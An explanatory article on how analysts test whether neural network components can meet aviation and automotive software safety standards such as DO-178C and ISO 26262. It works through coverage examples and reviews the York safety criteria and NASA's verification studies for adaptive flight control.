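# Gap Analyses of Software Safety Standards for Machine Learning

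## Software safety objectives and how a gap analysis tests them

In software safety, a gap analysis is an item-by-item study of whether a new technology can meet a standard. Here the technology is machine learning, in which a component learns its behaviour from training data instead of following rules a programmer wrote line by line. The standards are mostly DO-178C, for aircraft software, and ISO 26262, for electronics and software in road vehicles. Engineers wrote both with conventional programs in mind. Since the 1990s, researchers, regulators and industry groups have examined these standards and their predecessors to find out which items a neural network can meet. Their answers differ, partly because the standards require different kinds of things and partly because of choices analysts make before they judge any item.

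### DO-178C: a chain of requirements and 71 objectives

RTCA, an American standards body for aviation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued DO-178C in December 2011. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), trace the DO-178 series back to 1982. They describe the 1992 edition, DO-178B, as a complete rewrite and DO-178C as only an update of it, so most of the objectives applied to neural networks today date from 1992.

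Under DO-178C, engineers start from system requirements, which apply to the aircraft function as a whole, such as warning the crew when fuel is low. They refine these into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, such as raising the warning after three successive readings below 500 kg. They then develop an architecture and low-level requirements, detailed enough that a programmer needs no further information. In this example, the low-level requirements would be to add one to a counter at each low reading, reset it at any other reading, and raise the warning when it reaches three. The programmer writes source code from these, and a compiler turns the source code into executable object code, the file that the aircraft's computer runs.

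An objective is a result that the applicant for approval must show at some point on this chain. Cofer (2012), in *DO-178C*, diagrams the DO-178B objectives, with a compliance objective and a traceability objective on each step from system requirements down to source code, and further objectives for accuracy, consistency and verifiability at each level. Tests derived from the requirements are then run against the object code, and a last group of objectives covers whether those tests were good enough. Cofer sums up the aim as showing that the software implements its requirements "and nothing else", and having to show the "nothing else" part causes much of the trouble with neural networks.

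Annex A of DO-178C lists the objectives in ten tables. How many apply depends on the software level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Rapita Systems, a verification tool vendor, gives 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E. Adding up the objectives in the tables gives the same totals.

| Annex A table | Subject | Objectives at Level A | Objectives at Level D |
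|---|---|---|---|
| A-1 | Planning | 7 | 2 |
| A-2 | Development | 7 | 4 |
| A-3 | Verification of high-level requirements | 7 | 3 |
| A-4 | Verification of design | 13 | 1 |
| A-5 | Verification of code | 9 | 1 |
| A-6 | Testing of object code | 5 | 3 |
| A-7 | Verification of verification results | 9 | 1 |
| A-8 | Configuration management | 6 | 6 |
| A-9 | Quality assurance | 5 | 2 |
| A-10 | Certification liaison | 3 | 3 |
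| Total | | 71 | 26 |

The steps between levels are uneven. Going from D to C adds 36 objectives, most of them about low-level requirements and source code. Going from C to B adds seven: three on compatibility with the target computer, three on verifiability, and one on decision coverage, which requires tests to take every branch in the code both ways. Level A adds two more, including modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition inside a branch can change the outcome by itself.

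EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European regulator's guidance on using the standard, tells applicants to satisfy every objective for their software level. Applicants have more freedom over activities, the work done to meet the objectives, and may propose alternatives to those that DO-178C describes. Holloway and Graydon set out to reconstruct the argument that links the objectives to safety and found that neither DO-178C nor its companion volume of explanations usually explains why an objective is there. Structural coverage, the measure of how much code the tests have exercised, is among the few items with a stated reason. Whether the objectives work even for ordinary software is also disputed.

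### ISO 26262 Part 6: a V and its method tables

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) is the second edition of Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, and ISO confirmed it as current in 2024. Its reference process is V-shaped. Developers work down the left arm by specifying the software safety requirements, designing the architecture, and then designing and writing the individual units. They work up the right arm by verifying the units, integrating them and testing the finished software, so that each check corresponds to the design stage opposite it.

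The counterpart of the software level is the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which ranges from A (lowest) to D (highest). Developers derive it from the risk of the hazard, and it determines how strongly Part 6 recommends each method in its tables. In those tables, ++ means highly recommended, + means recommended, and o means no recommendation for or against.

Rows also come in two types. Rows numbered 1, 2, 3 are consecutive entries, and all the recommended ones apply. Rows numbered 2a, 2b, 2c are alternatives, and the developer picks a suitable combination of them, preferring those with higher grades. In both cases, the developer may use a method that isn't in the table if they explain why it meets the corresponding requirement.

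Under DO-178C, an applicant can change the activities but must still meet the objectives. ISO 26262 similarly allows a developer to replace a listed method, as long as the requirement stated above the method table is met. A finding that a listed method cannot work on a neural network therefore does not show that the requirement cannot be met, since a substitute may exist. It also follows that a count of "applicable" ISO 26262 methods measures something different from a count of achievable DO-178C objectives.

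Part 6 is also limited to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. It does not cover nominal performance, meaning how well the system does its job when nothing is broken. This limit is seldom noticeable with conventional software, but a pedestrian detector that runs exactly as its developers built it and still misses a pedestrian in fog does not fit clearly into either category.

### What a trained component consists of

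A neural network computes its outputs through many simple arithmetic steps, using stored numbers called weights. Developers gather data, often images labelled with the correct answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match those answers as closely as it can. A separate and usually short program, the inference code, reads the weights and applies them to new inputs in operation. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that training takes place offline on powerful machines and inference on constrained onboard hardware, and that small discrepancies can arise between the two.

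A frozen network keeps the weights it had when training ended, while an adaptive system continues to change its parameters during operation. The FAA calls these "learned" and "learning" AI, and will focus its first approvals on learned AI. This difference is important for a gap analysis because nearly all the evidence under either standard concerns an artefact that does not change after verification.

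### How a gap analysis proceeds

An analyst first chooses an edition of the standard, because editions differ in more than wording. In the first edition of Part 6 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), the rules for reading the method tables are in clause 4.2. In the 2018 edition they are in clause 4.3, and 4.2 contains the general conditions for compliance. For aviation, the analyst must also decide whether to include the supplements to DO-178C. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* explains that these supplements, which cover model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods, can add to the core objectives or replace some of them.

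A gap analysis then assumes a system, specifying whether it is frozen or adaptive, how critical it is, and which part of the network corresponds to which part of the development chain. DO-178C doesn't specify whether a weight is a requirement, code or data. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, treat the whole trained network as low-level requirements, from which a programmer can write source code directly. The applicant would then have to show that tests cover every requirement the network expresses, which they judge impossible because nobody can read those requirements off the weights. They also consider storing the weights as a parameter data item, a file that, like a configuration table, changes what the software does without changing its object code. The applicant would then have to verify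 all the behaviour that results from the file, which they also judge impossible for a large network. In both cases the problem is that nobody can interpret the weights, but it causes a different objective to fail, so two studies can agree about the technology and still publish different lists of failures.

The analyst then needs a unit of judgment, which can be an objective, an activity, a requirement or one row of a method table. A study that mixes these units will get totals that mean little.

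Four verdicts are enough for most gap analyses. An item is met as written, met after adaptation, not applicable, or not satisfiable. It is not applicable if nothing in a learned model corresponds to it, and not satisfiable if something does but the applicant has no way to show the result. Analysts easily confuse the last two because neither leaves any evidence of compliance to record. ISO 26262 keeps them separate by letting a developer either drop a requirement by showing that it does not apply, or defend non-compliance with a rationale that someone then evaluates. For example, a requirement for an architectural breakdown does not apply to a single network that runs as one unbroken sequence of arithmetic, because the network has no internal components to divide. A tracing requirement still applies because the weights determine what the network does, so an applicant who cannot say which weights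 serve which requirement must account for the gap.

Confusing "not applicable" with "not satisfiable" also distorts the percentage of objectives met. Suppose a study looks at 20 objectives and finds 12 met, five not applicable and three not satisfiable. The network meets 60 per cent of all the objectives, or 80 per cent of the applicable ones. If an analyst classifies the three unsatisfiable objectives as not applicable, the second figure rises to 100 per cent.

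The analyst judges each objective by its wording, which sets what it literally requires, and its intent, which is the kind of error it is meant to exclude. For most objectives and most conventional software, satisfying one also satisfies the other. Where it does not, the analyst proposes a change, which may be a narrower system, an extra activity or a new objective. Aviation has revised its objectives before, in the formal methods supplement, which allows mathematical proof about a program to replace most kinds of test. Engineers must still test that the object code is compatible with the target computer.

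### A frozen runway detector

One example is a neural network that receives an image from a camera on an aircraft's nose and reports whether a runway is in view. The developers trained it on the ground, and its weights do not change in flight.

One configuration management objective requires every version of every item to carry an unambiguous label. Developers can meet it as written by giving the weights file, the inference code and the training images version numbers and checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues call the configuration management objectives technology-agnostic and expect trouble only from the size of the data sets. The labels also satisfy the objective's intent. Holloway and Graydon explain that without them nobody could tell which version a given piece of evidence was about, and a checksum identifies the version of a weights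 file as well as it does that of source code.

Structural coverage goes differently. Here is the inference code for one layer with two inputs and two neurons, the units that each compute one output:

```
for i in 1..2:
    z = 0
    for j in 1..2:
        z = z + w[i][j] * x[j]
    if z < 0:
        z = 0
    y[i] = z
```

The last test, which replaces negative sums with zero, is a common activation function called ReLU. Suppose the first neuron scores "runway" with weights 1.0 and −0.5, and the second scores "no runway" with weights −1.0 and 0.5. For an image represented by the numbers 0.8 and 0.2, the first sum is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The second is −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7, which ReLU changes to zero, so "runway" has the higher score and is the layer's result.

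Every line has now run. Both loops have repeated and ended, and the branch on z, which runs once for each neuron, has gone both ways. Since that branch contains a single condition, MC/DC requires nothing more than decision coverage, so one image has achieved 100 per cent on the strictest coverage measure in DO-178C.

A second image, 0.2 and 0.8, gives sums of −0.2 and 0.2, and the layer reports no runway. This is the opposite of the first result, but coverage is unchanged because it was already complete. Swapping the two rows of weights, as a faulty training run might, would make the layer miss the runway in the first image, and the coverage report would still be identical. For the fuel warning, coverage could have revealed a gap in the tests. If no test supplied three low readings in a row, the report would show that the line that raises the warning never ran.

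The same is true of full-sized networks. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten randomly picked inputs through each of their test networks and got 100 per cent code coverage every time. Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that respond strongly enough to at least one test, never rose above 34 per cent. Dmitriev and colleagues quote the paper's remark that one random input was enough for full code coverage.

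The result depends on how the code is written. In the loop above, both neurons share one branch. If a code generator wrote out each neuron separately, each would have its own branch, and developers would need both images to cover all four outcomes. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, conclude that full MC/DC is trivial for tanh, a smooth activation function with no branch, and intractable for ReLU. The ReLU conclusion makes sense if each neuron counts as a separate decision, because developers must then find images that push every neuron in a large network to either side of zero. Full coverage can therefore be trivial or intractable for the same weights, depending on the code, which makes it a poor guide to what the network has learned.

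Code coverage is meant to help reveal behaviour that the requirements don't call for. *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) gives the reasoning for conventional code. If the tests cover every case in the requirements and some code has still not run, either the software does something that no requirement-based test exercises or that code is unreachable. In the runway detector, unintended behaviour would be in the weights, and coverage would not reveal it because the code that reads the weights runs in full whatever they contain. Coverage can still usefully expose a dead branch in the arithmetic library, though that was never the main concern.

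An analyst who reads the structural coverage objective literally will therefore enter "met as written". An analyst who considers its intent will enter "met after adaptation" if some other measure can serve the same purpose, and "not satisfiable" if none can. Dmitriev and colleagues state that the coverage objectives are achievable but generally not representative for this kind of code, and that developers need additional activities to detect unintended functionality.

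Neuron coverage is one candidate for those activities, but Cheng and colleagues doubt that it brings much direct benefit. They argue that each branch condition in ordinary code corresponds to a natural division of the possible inputs, whereas nobody can enforce a meaning on an individual neuron. They would measure coverage over the data instead. For the runway detector, that could mean listing the conditions it will meet, such as dusk, rain, snow on the surface or a displaced threshold, and checking which combinations the test images contain. A missing combination would indicate a gap in testing, as an unexecuted line does in ordinary code.

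## Safety lifecycles for neural networks proposed in the 1990s and early 2000s

Researchers were looking for safety evidence about neural networks well before DO-178C, but Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007), in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*, found very little about artificial intelligence in the standards of the time. By their account, IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, allowed neural networks in safety-critical systems only at SIL 1, its lowest safety integrity level. One anticipated use was the "safety bag", an external monitor that keeps a system from entering an unsafe state. In most safety-related applications, a network could have an advisory role but did not make the final decision where the consequences could be severe.

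The early proposals designed new lifecycles for neural networks instead of judging existing objectives one by one. A safety lifecycle sets the order of development work and the points at which engineers look for hazards and collect evidence. The proposals differed on whether that evidence should be about how the developers worked or what the finished network does.

### Evidence about how developers worked

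In 1996 Bedford, Morgan and Austin published a paper on what a standard for certifying neural networks would have to require. Kurd, Kelly and Austin report that many of its requirements dealt with managing the team and with coding, including the use of formal (mathematical) methods. They object that the paper never explained how these requirements made the network's behaviour safer. Austin co-wrote both papers, so he was partly criticising his own work.

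The objection has merit, because even flawless inference code will apply faulty weights, as in the runway detector. But the problem isn't unique to neural networks, since Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C seldom explains its objectives either.

Rodvold's 1999 process model was designed specifically for neural networks in critical applications and relied heavily on documenting each phase of development. Kurd, Kelly and Austin criticise its need for a complete specification at the start as highly idealistic, because developers usually turn to learning when they have too little initial data to specify the behaviour. They also think it concentrates on non-functional properties, such as memory and running time, at the expense of what the network computes. Kurd and Kelly (2003), in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, had already cited the model as an example of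 a lifecycle with no provision for hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm.

The point about specification is also an objection to DO-178C, whose low-level requirements must be detailed enough that a programmer has nothing left to decide. The dismissal of documentation goes too far, because records identify which network produced each test result, though they don't show that the network is safe.

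*Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) keeps NASA's conventional lifecycle and adds neural network items to each phase. These include data checks, such as whether there is enough training data for the number of weights and whether the test data is independent of the training data. Pullum, Taylor and Darrah later wrote book-length NASA guidance on the subject.

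### Kurd and Kelly's four criteria

Kurd and Kelly, at the University of York, started from the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The UK's Defence Standard 00-55 required a safety case for safety-related military software and distinguished arguments based on analysis from those based on testing. Kurd and Kelly thought that work on neural networks had produced mostly test-based arguments for high performance, and that high-criticality applications would need analysis as well.

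The top goal, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its safety-critical context. Goals G2 to G5 support G1.

| Criterion | Failure it excludes | Evidence it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| G2: the network maps inputs to outputs safely | A hazardous output for a valid input, or a hazardous jump in output over a series of inputs | Analysis of the network's internal structure, down to neurons and weights |
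| G3: observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable | Learning that makes a safe output hazardous, fails to absorb the training samples in time, or exceeds memory or response-time limits | Limits on learning, derived from hazard analysis |
| G4: the network tolerates faults in its inputs | A hazardous output caused by an input outside the valid range | Detection and suppression of such inputs, and coverage of the input space |
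| G5: the network does not create hazardous outputs | An output that is missing or outside a safe region, whatever the cause | Output monitors or bounds, with black-box methods allowed |

In 2003, G2 required the network to map its inputs "correctly", meaning in agreement with the target function. The 2007 version replaced "correctly" with "safely", meaning that developers have removed or controlled the hazards in the mapping. Both versions allow the network to cover only part of the target function. The later paper says that certification could rest on such a "partial-but-safe" network if developers have identified and mitigated every hazard in the part it covers, but it does not settle what should handle the remaining cases.

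G2 also needs the most demanding evidence of all the criteria. Kurd and Kelly distinguish pedagogical analysis, which treats a network as a black box and studies its outputs for given inputs, from decompositional analysis, which works out what the individual neurons and weights contribute. They consider pedagogical analysis insufficient for G2 because a test set yields an overall error but no explanation of any particular output. Without such explanations, an analyst has trouble finding the hazards, let alone controlling them. Kurd and Kelly reject ensembles of differently built networks for the same reason, because although these did better on test sets, nobody could determine what function each member performed.

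G3 mainly concerns networks that keep learning. A network adapting to new conditions can forget what it learned earlier, so an output that was safe at approval may become hazardous later. G4 is optional in the 2003 paper because some applications can guarantee clean inputs. G5 resembles G2 but concerns only the output, and it must hold even when the input is corrupt.

The 2007 paper lists the faults behind each failure, which for G2 include a weight with the wrong value, an unsuitable number or arrangement of neurons, and a misplaced connection. To identify a wrong weight, an engineer must know what its value should be. Nobody can know this in an ordinary network, because training spreads each behaviour over many weights, and many different sets of weights can give nearly the same outputs. Kurd and Kelly therefore needed a network in which individual weights have a meaning.

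### Networks that engineers can read as rules

One proposed lifecycle used a "hybrid" neural network, whose structure represents explicit if-then rules. Experts write down the rules they know, and an algorithm converts these rules into neurons, connections and weights. Training then adjusts the weights, and another algorithm converts the trained network back into rules.

An invented example shows how a single neuron can represent a rule. Suppose part of an engine controller has two inputs, "temperature high" and "shaft speed high", each graded from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The neuron multiplies each input by 4, adds the results and triggers a fuel reduction if the sum exceeds 6. Each input can contribute at most 4, so neither can trigger the reduction alone, but together they can reach 8. The neuron therefore represents the rule "if temperature is high and speed is high, reduce fuel".

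If further training raises the speed weight to 7, high speed alone is enough to trigger the rule, which becomes "if speed is high, reduce fuel". An engineer reading this rule can see, before running any tests, that it might cut thrust during take-off, when high speed is normal.

The engineer can also prevent the change while still allowing some learning, by requiring both weights to stay between 3.5 and 5.5. Neither input can then exceed the threshold of 6 alone, because its weight is at most 5.5, but both at full strength always exceed it, because their weights add up to at least 7. Training therefore cannot remove either of the two conditions, though it can still move the point at which the controller acts. For example, when both inputs are 0.7, weights of 4 give 5.6 and no fuel reduction, whereas weights of 5 give 7.0 and a reduction.

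Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, developed this idea for the fuzzy self-organising map, a neural network in which "fuzzy" means that a condition such as "high" can hold to a degree. They chose it because engineers can describe its behaviour in both words and numbers. An earlier paper, *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005), applied a constrained network of fuzzy rules to a jet engine. Engine control suits the method because quantities such as temperature and shaft speed already have physical meanings that an analyst can use in a rule.

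Readable rules would also ease the problem that Dmitriev and colleagues found in treating a trained network as low-level requirements. The rules extracted from a hybrid network could serve as those requirements instead, as long as the extraction algorithm reproduces what the network does.

### The loop between hazard analysis and learning

Kurd, Kelly and Austin base their lifecycle on this conversion between rules and weights. The lifecycle begins with intentionally incomplete requirements. Experts turn what they know into rules, and engineers use these rules and other data to list possible system hazards.

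Engineers then use a functional hazard analysis to examine how each rule could lead to a hazard. They may add a rule to block a particular hazard, or mark a rule as critical so that the team can prepare training data aimed at it. An algorithm inserts the resulting rules into the network.

In the first stage of training, called dynamic learning, the network may gain neurons as well as new weights. Between epochs (passes through the training data), engineers extract the network's current rules and assess them for hazards. If they find a hazard, they can correct the rules by hand or assemble new training data to steer the learning away from it. They repeat this until the network performs well enough and they find no unacceptable hazards.

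A second functional hazard analysis covers changes that later learning could make. For a network of logical rules, it examines what would happen if learning added, removed or inverted a condition. For a fuzzy network, it examines how far the numbers in a rule may change. The engineers build the resulting limits into the network and put the rules back into it. Learning then continues in a restricted form, called static learning, which can adjust values within the limits but cannot change the network's structure. The proposed lifecycle would allow static learning to continue after deployment.

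Development thus goes from rules down to weights and back up twice, so the process is drawn as a W. MathWorks' *Verification and Validation for AI* describes a different W-shaped process, credited to EASA and the company Daedalean, which adds stages for data management, training and the verification of learning.

The loop gives engineers something specific to analyse for hazards during training, which critics said Rodvold's model lacked. The loop also depends heavily on the two conversion algorithms. If extraction leaves out part of the network's behaviour, the rules that engineers declare safe will differ from the network on board. The 2007 paper presents its lifecycle's safety arguments as potential ones and leaves their full assessment to other work.

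### Applying the criteria to millions of weights

Kurd and Kelly intended the criteria for most types of neural network, so they ought to apply to a large frozen network, such as a runway detector. If such a detector took in images of 224 by 224 pixels and its first layer had 1,000 neurons, each connected to every pixel, that layer alone would have about 50 million weights.

G3 is the easiest to meet. A frozen network cannot forget anything in flight. Kurd and Kelly suggest allowing learning during development and forbidding it in deployment, so that later changes do not invalidate the safety argument. When developers retrain the detector on the ground, they can run the old and new versions on the same stored images and check whether any answers have become worse. The number of weights makes little difference to this comparison.

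Output bounds for G5 don't depend on the size of the network either, but they are less useful here than in an engine controller, where a monitor can block a fuel command that would overheat the turbine. The runway detector has only two outputs, "runway" and "no runway", and both are always within bounds. To catch a wrong output, the monitor would need another source of information, such as the aircraft's position and a map of airfields.

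G4 is difficult to apply because it is not always clear what counts as a faulty input. The 2003 paper defines a faulty input as one outside the specified input set. That set can be a range of degrees for a temperature sensor, but every camera image of the right size has legal pixel values, including a picture of a motorway or one taken through a dirty lens. Developers could train a second network to recognise unsuitable images, but they would also have to show that this network was safe.

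The approach fails at G2. A computer could print a formula for every neuron in the first layer, but its conditions would concern the brightness of particular pixels, which a hazard analyst cannot connect with a missed runway as one can connect "speed is high" with a loss of thrust. The lifecycle also needs initial rules from experts, and no expert can write down, in terms of pixels, what makes an image show a runway. In gap-analysis terms, G2 is not satisfiable for this detector with the evidence Kurd and Kelly require. Accepting test results instead would make it satisfiable, but they explicitly ruled that out.

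The proposal reserves neural networks for problems where conventional software is inappropriate, yet its method works best where experts can already state much of the answer as rules. Engine control falls in between, because engineers know the general form of the rules and can leave the exact values to training. The method cannot handle image recognition, which is now among the main reasons for putting neural networks in cars and aircraft. Kurd and Kelly foresaw part of the difficulty when they warned that constraints added for safety could restrict a network's performance too much.

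Several ideas in later standards work already appear in these papers. The partial-but-safe network and the bounds on outputs both limit what a learned function may do. The rule checks between epochs separate verifying the training from testing the finished software. The papers treat data in less detail. Mackall and colleagues call for verifying the training set, and the York lifecycle derives some training sets from hazard analysis, but none of the four criteria covers how developers should collect, label or version the data. Flawed training samples come up only under G4, as something the network should withstand. The criteria also set no acceptable error rate, do not become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, and do not address differences between the computer that trains a network and the one that runs it.

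## NASA's verification studies for neural flight control

NASA developed its Intelligent Flight Control System for a modified F-15 fighter. The system used neural networks to keep the aircraft controllable after a failure such as a jammed rudder or a missing control surface. Its inputs, like those of the jet engine controller, were physical quantities with known ranges. Between 2002 and 2008, NASA published or sponsored three studies of how to verify such networks, each starting from a different standard.

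### Two networks on one aircraft

The F-15's flight controller used stability coefficients, numbers that express how strongly an aircraft responds to a change such as a degree of sideslip or a movement of the rudder. Mackall and colleagues describe two neural networks that worked with these coefficients.

The pre-trained network stored the coefficients of the undamaged aircraft. Developers trained it on the ground, using wind tunnel data and an existing aerodynamic database, and then fixed its weights. The version that flew approximated 26 coefficients with small sub-networks, each with three to five inputs, such as Mach number, altitude and angle of attack. Its specification required it to run about 40 times a second on the aircraft's processor, with a maximum error below roughly 15 per cent of each coefficient's range.

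The other network, called a Dynamic Cell Structure, kept learning in flight. It divides the surface it is learning into regions, represents each region by a point, and returns the point nearest to each input. It received the pre-trained network's coefficients and processed sensor data. If the rudder jammed, the sensor data would stop matching the stored model of a healthy F-15, and the learning network would send the flight controller updated values.

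Testers can check the pre-trained network by comparing its outputs with known values, but they have no such values for the learning network because its weights depend on what has happened during the flight. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, who worked on the project's verification, wrote that adaptive controllers can handle catastrophic changes but are safe to use only if engineers can verify and validate them. NASA's draft rules required an independent team to repeat the verification work on every crewed mission and every programme costing more than $100 million, and that team would need written guidance on what to check.

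### Extending NASA's ordinary process

Broderick (1997), working under a NASA contract, had already tried to change software standards to include neural networks, with evaluation tools for each phase of development. Mackall and colleagues took the verification and validation paragraphs of IEEE/EIA 12207.0, a general software lifecycle standard, and considered what each kind of check would involve for a neural network.

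The usual procedures were mostly sufficient for contracts and documentation. Code verification also changed little, because it concerns the network's software and not its training. Testers can use ordinary white-box tests, which examine a program's internal paths. Almost everything specific to learning therefore comes under requirements and design. The requirements must describe the learning algorithm, the arrangement of neurons, the acceptable error and the point at which training stops. Engineers must also check that loading the weights into the aircraft does not change them, a step that the York criteria did not cover.

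Several of the design checks can reveal errors that an average score would hide. In sensitivity analysis, engineers calculate how quickly the output changes around each point and look for unexpected jumps. They also check how the inputs are scaled. If one input runs from 0 to 0.5 and another from 0 to 100,000, the computed error can round to zero, and the network will seem to have learned when it has not.

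The study's rule of thumb for the number of training examples needed is the number of weights divided by the permitted error. An error of 1 per cent therefore requires 100 examples per weight. That is feasible for small networks like those on the F-15, but the 50 million weights in the first layer of the runway detector described earlier would require five billion images.

The test data in the study's sample tables are less independent than the study calls for. In one series, the training values for a coefficient are 0.000371 at 2 degrees of sideslip and 0.00093 at 5 degrees. The test value at 3.5 degrees is 0.00065, which is their average. All the other test values in the series except the last are also averages of the neighbouring training values, apart from rounding. The last, at 20 degrees, repeats a training point almost exactly. Such a test can show that the network interpolates smoothly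 between its training points, but it cannot reveal an error in the aerodynamic database, because the expected answers would contain the same error.

The sample specification replaces any input outside the training range with the nearest value inside it. An F-15 at 3,000 feet would get coefficients for 5,000 feet, the lowest altitude in the training data. This keeps the network within the range it learned, but its answer is for a different flight condition. The training data also left out the landing configuration, and the network flew only as experimental software within a limited range of speeds and altitudes.

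Mackall and colleagues left most verification of in-flight learning to later research. For the Dynamic Cell Structure, they suggest comparing different versions of the software, inspecting graphs of its output, testing each module, and examining the whole boundary of the operating range instead of only its corners and midpoints. These checks can find programming errors and odd behaviour in the cases engineers try, but they do not show what the network will have learned after an hour in a damaged aircraft.

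### A supplement to IEEE 1012

Taylor's *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks* collected promising techniques and announced a comprehensive guide. Pullum, Taylor and Darrah (2007) wrote that guide, *Guidance for the verification and validation of neural networks*, as a supplement to IEEE Std 1012-1998, a general standard for software verification and validation. The guide draws on more than five years of applied research, and Taylor had worked on the flight qualification of the Intelligent Flight Control System.

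The guide follows the standard's six processes: management, acquisition, supply, development, operation and maintenance. A verifier can look up a task in IEEE 1012 and find methods for carrying it out on a neural network. Three of the subjects that Pullum and colleagues cover show what this adds:

- Training set analysis makes the data something to verify, alongside the requirements, design and code.
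- Configuration management extends to the network's training and design. Without those records, a developer could identify a weights file but not explain how it came about.
- Operational monitors continue the checking in flight, which matters most for a network that is still learning.

The guide also covers hazard analysis and rule extraction, which the York lifecycle combined. But IEEE 1012 is not an airworthiness standard, so a developer who completed all its tasks would still have to satisfy the FAA, which at the time expected compliance with DO-178B or an accepted alternative.

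### Jacklin's certification gaps

*Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) started from DO-178B. The only adaptive controllers the FAA had approved for commercial use relied on gain scheduling. In this method, engineers work out control settings, called gains, for a fixed list of flight conditions, and the computer selects the set that fits. Engineers can test each set separately, but no list can cover every way an aircraft might be damaged, so researchers wanted controllers that learn.

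Jacklin condensed DO-178B into 25 topics and judged whether each was harder to satisfy for adaptive software than for conventional software. He marked six as harder: performance requirements, software requirements, the verification plan, test cases, lifecycle data, and the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, in which an applicant explains how it will comply. Because these judgments are comparative, adaptive software may still fail to satisfy a topic he marked as no harder. His topics are also broader than the individual DO-178C objectives assessed in a 2015 NASA contractor report and an FAA study of adaptive systems. For example, he combines design and traceability into one topic and marks it as no harder without giving a reason. Dmitriev and colleagues, however, later found that nobody could read a trained network's requirements from its weights.

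Some developers argued that existing methods could satisfy every DO-178B guideline. Jacklin replies that a developer can always write the required documents, but that DO-178B gives no way to measure whether those documents are adequate. The FAA and its designated engineering representative make that judgment, and part of the gap was that they had no previously approved learning controller for comparison.

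DO-178B recommends that requirements be testable. For a conventional controller, these include gain margin and phase margin, which measure how far the system is from instability. An adaptive controller changes its own gains, so neither margin has a fixed value. Jacklin proposes new metrics and shared simulation benchmarks. He also suggests that a system the pilot switches on might qualify for a lower safety category, and cites an autopilot on Cirrus aircraft with a button that levels the wings.

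In the verification plan and test cases, an applicant would have to show that the learning algorithm reaches the right solution quickly enough and remains stable. Jacklin calls this the crux of an acceptable certification plan, but several obstacles make it difficult.

A neural network may have no single correct set of weights. For example, a neuron might compute a weighted sum of the readings from two accelerometers that measure the same acceleration. When both sensors work, weights of 1 and 3 give the same output as weights of 2 and 2, so a test cannot identify either pair as correct. But if the second sensor fails and reads zero, weights of 1 and 3 give half the output of weights of 2 and 2.

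Good control can also interfere with learning. Once the controller has nearly eliminated the error, the algorithm has little to learn from and may start fitting its weights to sensor noise, which can make it unstable. Engineers can add a small disturbance, which makes the control less steady, or switch learning off when the error is low. Jacklin considers the effects of such fixes hard to verify by analysis but fairly easy to evaluate in simulation.

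Simulation is limited by the number of parameter combinations, which grows quickly as parameters are added. Testing five values of each parameter requires 5³ = 125 runs for three parameters (Jacklin gives 243, which is 3⁵) and almost ten million for ten.

The mathematical alternative is a Lyapunov proof, which Mackall and colleagues had reported that the F-15 project planned to use. The engineer writes the aircraft's deviation from steady flight as a list of numbers x, which changes according to dx/dt = Ax, where the matrix A describes how the aircraft responds. The engineer then looks for a function V(x) that is positive for any deviation and never increases over time. The usual choice is V = xᵀPx, where P is a positive-definite matrix that satisfies AᵀP + PA = −Q for a chosen positive-definite Q.

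When the state is a single number x, the equation becomes dx/dt = −ax. Choosing V = x² gives dV/dt = −2ax², which is negative for any positive a, so the stability proof succeeds. If a is 2 per second, a disturbance halves in about 0.35 seconds. If a is 0.02 per second, halving takes about 35 seconds. The stability condition holds in both cases, even though 35 seconds could be far too slow in a damaged aircraft. If damage makes the value of a negative, the disturbance grows and the proof no longer applies.

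Jacklin objects that the proof does not guarantee how fast learning converges and depends on a model of the aircraft that damage may invalidate. He adds that few engineers or certification officials understand such proofs, and he thinks it quite possible that the proofs will never provide enough assurance for certification.

Jacklin's remedies rely mainly on better simulation. RASCLE, a tool at NASA's Langley Research Center, searches in the direction where stability falls fastest, so it can find unstable regions in fewer runs. Engineers could also test the learning algorithm alone on an artificial aircraft model with one known solution. That would show that the algorithm works under ideal conditions, but not that it works when the weights have many possible solutions. Where reliability remains unproven, Jacklin sees no option except to require the controller to do less or to monitor it in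 flight.

Under DO-178B, developers define their tests before writing code, but control engineers often go straight to simulation and adjust the design until it works, without recording the failed attempts. Jacklin considered this a problem for conventional controllers too, but a worse one for adaptive controllers because they are more complex. He hoped NASA's research programme on resilient aircraft control would establish good test practices that commercial developers could use in their planning.

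Jacklin treats fault tolerance as a major gap, although it is not one of his 25 topics. For redundancy, DO-178B favours two different implementations that calculate the same answer, so each can check the other. Two learning controllers may reach the same final state by different routes, so a disagreement along the way would not show that either had failed. Jacklin offers no solution to this problem.

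No approved certification plan for a learning controller existed to serve as an example. Jacklin suggests supplementing the plan with a safety case once enough good practice exists. He questions whether showing that developers followed every best practice would prove the aircraft safe, but concedes that software could also meet the spirit of DO-178B and still be unsafe.

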